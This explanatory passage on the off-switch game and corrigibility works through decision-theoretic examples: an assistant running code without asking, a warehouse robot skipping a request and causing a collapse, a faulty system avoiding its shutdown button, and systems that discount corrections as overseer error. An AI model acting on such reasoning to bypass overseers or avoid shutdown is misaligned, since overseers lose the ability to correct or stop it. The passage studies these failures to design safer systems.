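Even a perfectly rational overseer can give a system reason not to defer if the two have different information. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code that would delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

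| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average for them. A user on version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking, which risks a loss of only 1, and asks about the newer code, which could crash the computer, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

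If the assistant could tell the user everything it had seen, it could always defer without losing anything. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the user some more information, or letting the assistant send a slightly longer message, makes the assistant defer less often.

A system may also fail to ask because it correctly predicts that the overseer won't step in. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a damaged shelf bracket. Taking an item from that shelf would be worth −840, and +430 if the shelf were sound. The operator can't see the damage and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so they would expect the job to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and approve it. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack collapses.

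The remedy is for the robot and the operator both to understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns of the danger from the request and stops the robot. A more accurate estimate of the operator's judgement wouldn't have helped, because the robot had already predicted the operator's decision correctly.

### Fixed and learned estimates compared

Designers could fix the reliability estimate so high that the system always defers, or they could let the system learn the estimate. The table uses the earlier example of an action worth +10 or −10. In every case the system believes the action has a 0.7 probability of being good, but in the last two columns the true probability is 0.3.

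| System | Belief right, e = 0.1 | Belief right, e = 0.4 | Belief wrong, e = 0.1 | Belief wrong, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 6 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Learns e correctly | 6 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Confuses 0.1 with 0.4 | 4 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

When the system's belief about the action is right, a correct estimate of e gains 1 over always deferring, but only with the unreliable overseer. When the belief is wrong, the same estimate loses 3, because it leads the system to act on its mistaken belief instead of deferring to an overseer who is right 60% of the time. Different payoffs would change the sizes of these gains and losses, but the case for learning e would still depend on the system being right about the action. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the system is wrong.

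A confident system also needs a more precise estimate than anyone is likely to have. Rob's limit was an error rate of 1.2%. In 400 test decisions with known answers, an overseer who errs 1% of the time will typically make two to six mistakes, which gives estimates from 0.5% to 1.5%. These estimates fall on both sides of the limit, so chance alone could decide whether Rob asks.

A learned estimate of the overseer's reliability is least trustworthy when the system has the wrong values, because the system then counts valid corrections as the overseer's errors. Each of these corrections lowers the estimate and makes the system less likely to accept the next one.

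Fixing the estimate high has a different drawback if the system also uses it to infer values, because a low β is the safer assumption when interpreting feedback. But a low β gives the system a reason to bypass the overseer, so no single value is cautious for both purposes. Neth adds that a system that ruled out misleading answers would do badly at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

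### Making acceptance independent of the estimate

Designers can avoid this conflict by having the system stop when told to, however unreliable it estimates the overseer's judgement to be. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carey argues for separating corrigibility from value learning because people can check a small shutdown module much more thoroughly than a prior, a reward function and a model of human error. In his example, a system with hard-coded shutdown earned 0.9 on average, even though a tenth of the systems were faulty.

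Hard-coding works only if the system can't avoid the button, and Carey's faulty system avoided it when another route was available. A large reward for shutting down made the healthy systems shut down too. Setting the shutdown reward equal to what the system expected from carrying on was fragile, because even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button brought the problem back. Carey concludes that the system also needs a small incentive to keep the hard-coded module, and that this incentive must hold even if the rest of its design contains errors.

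Later proposals try to build in acceptance of correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference and keeping the off switch working separate objectives, and ranks both strictly above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for changing any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. The off-switch game, by contrast, assumes a system that already tries to serve a person's values, and how to build such a system is an unsolved problem.

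A system that always defers will obey mistaken stops. In the table, always deferring to the unreliable overseer lost 1 when the system was right. The loss can be much larger if stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a car in fast traffic. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires a system to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances, because different situations may call for different behaviour. But if the system judges whether those circumstances apply, an error in its judgement can again stop it from deferring. Designers could settle some cases in advance by restricting who can use the switch. The car could then ignore the toddler, who isn't an authorised user, without estimating anyone's β.

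A system can accept being stopped without agreeing with the person who stops it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language models may give way to a mistaken person because training has taught them that a challenge usually means their answer was wrong. To an observer, giving way looks the same as correcting a real error. A system could instead stop, explain why it thinks the overseer is mistaken, and use its estimate of the overseer's reliability to decide how much to learn from the stop.

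Accepting a stop also doesn't require the system to ask permission for everything. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks before picking up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless. The robot could ask less often by seeking approval for whole plans, but people judge long plans less reliably than single steps, so it would get more mistaken answers. A robot that acts without asking but always stops when told avoids both problems. However, this approach depends on the overseer noticing that something is wrong, and the warehouse operator could not see the damaged bracket.
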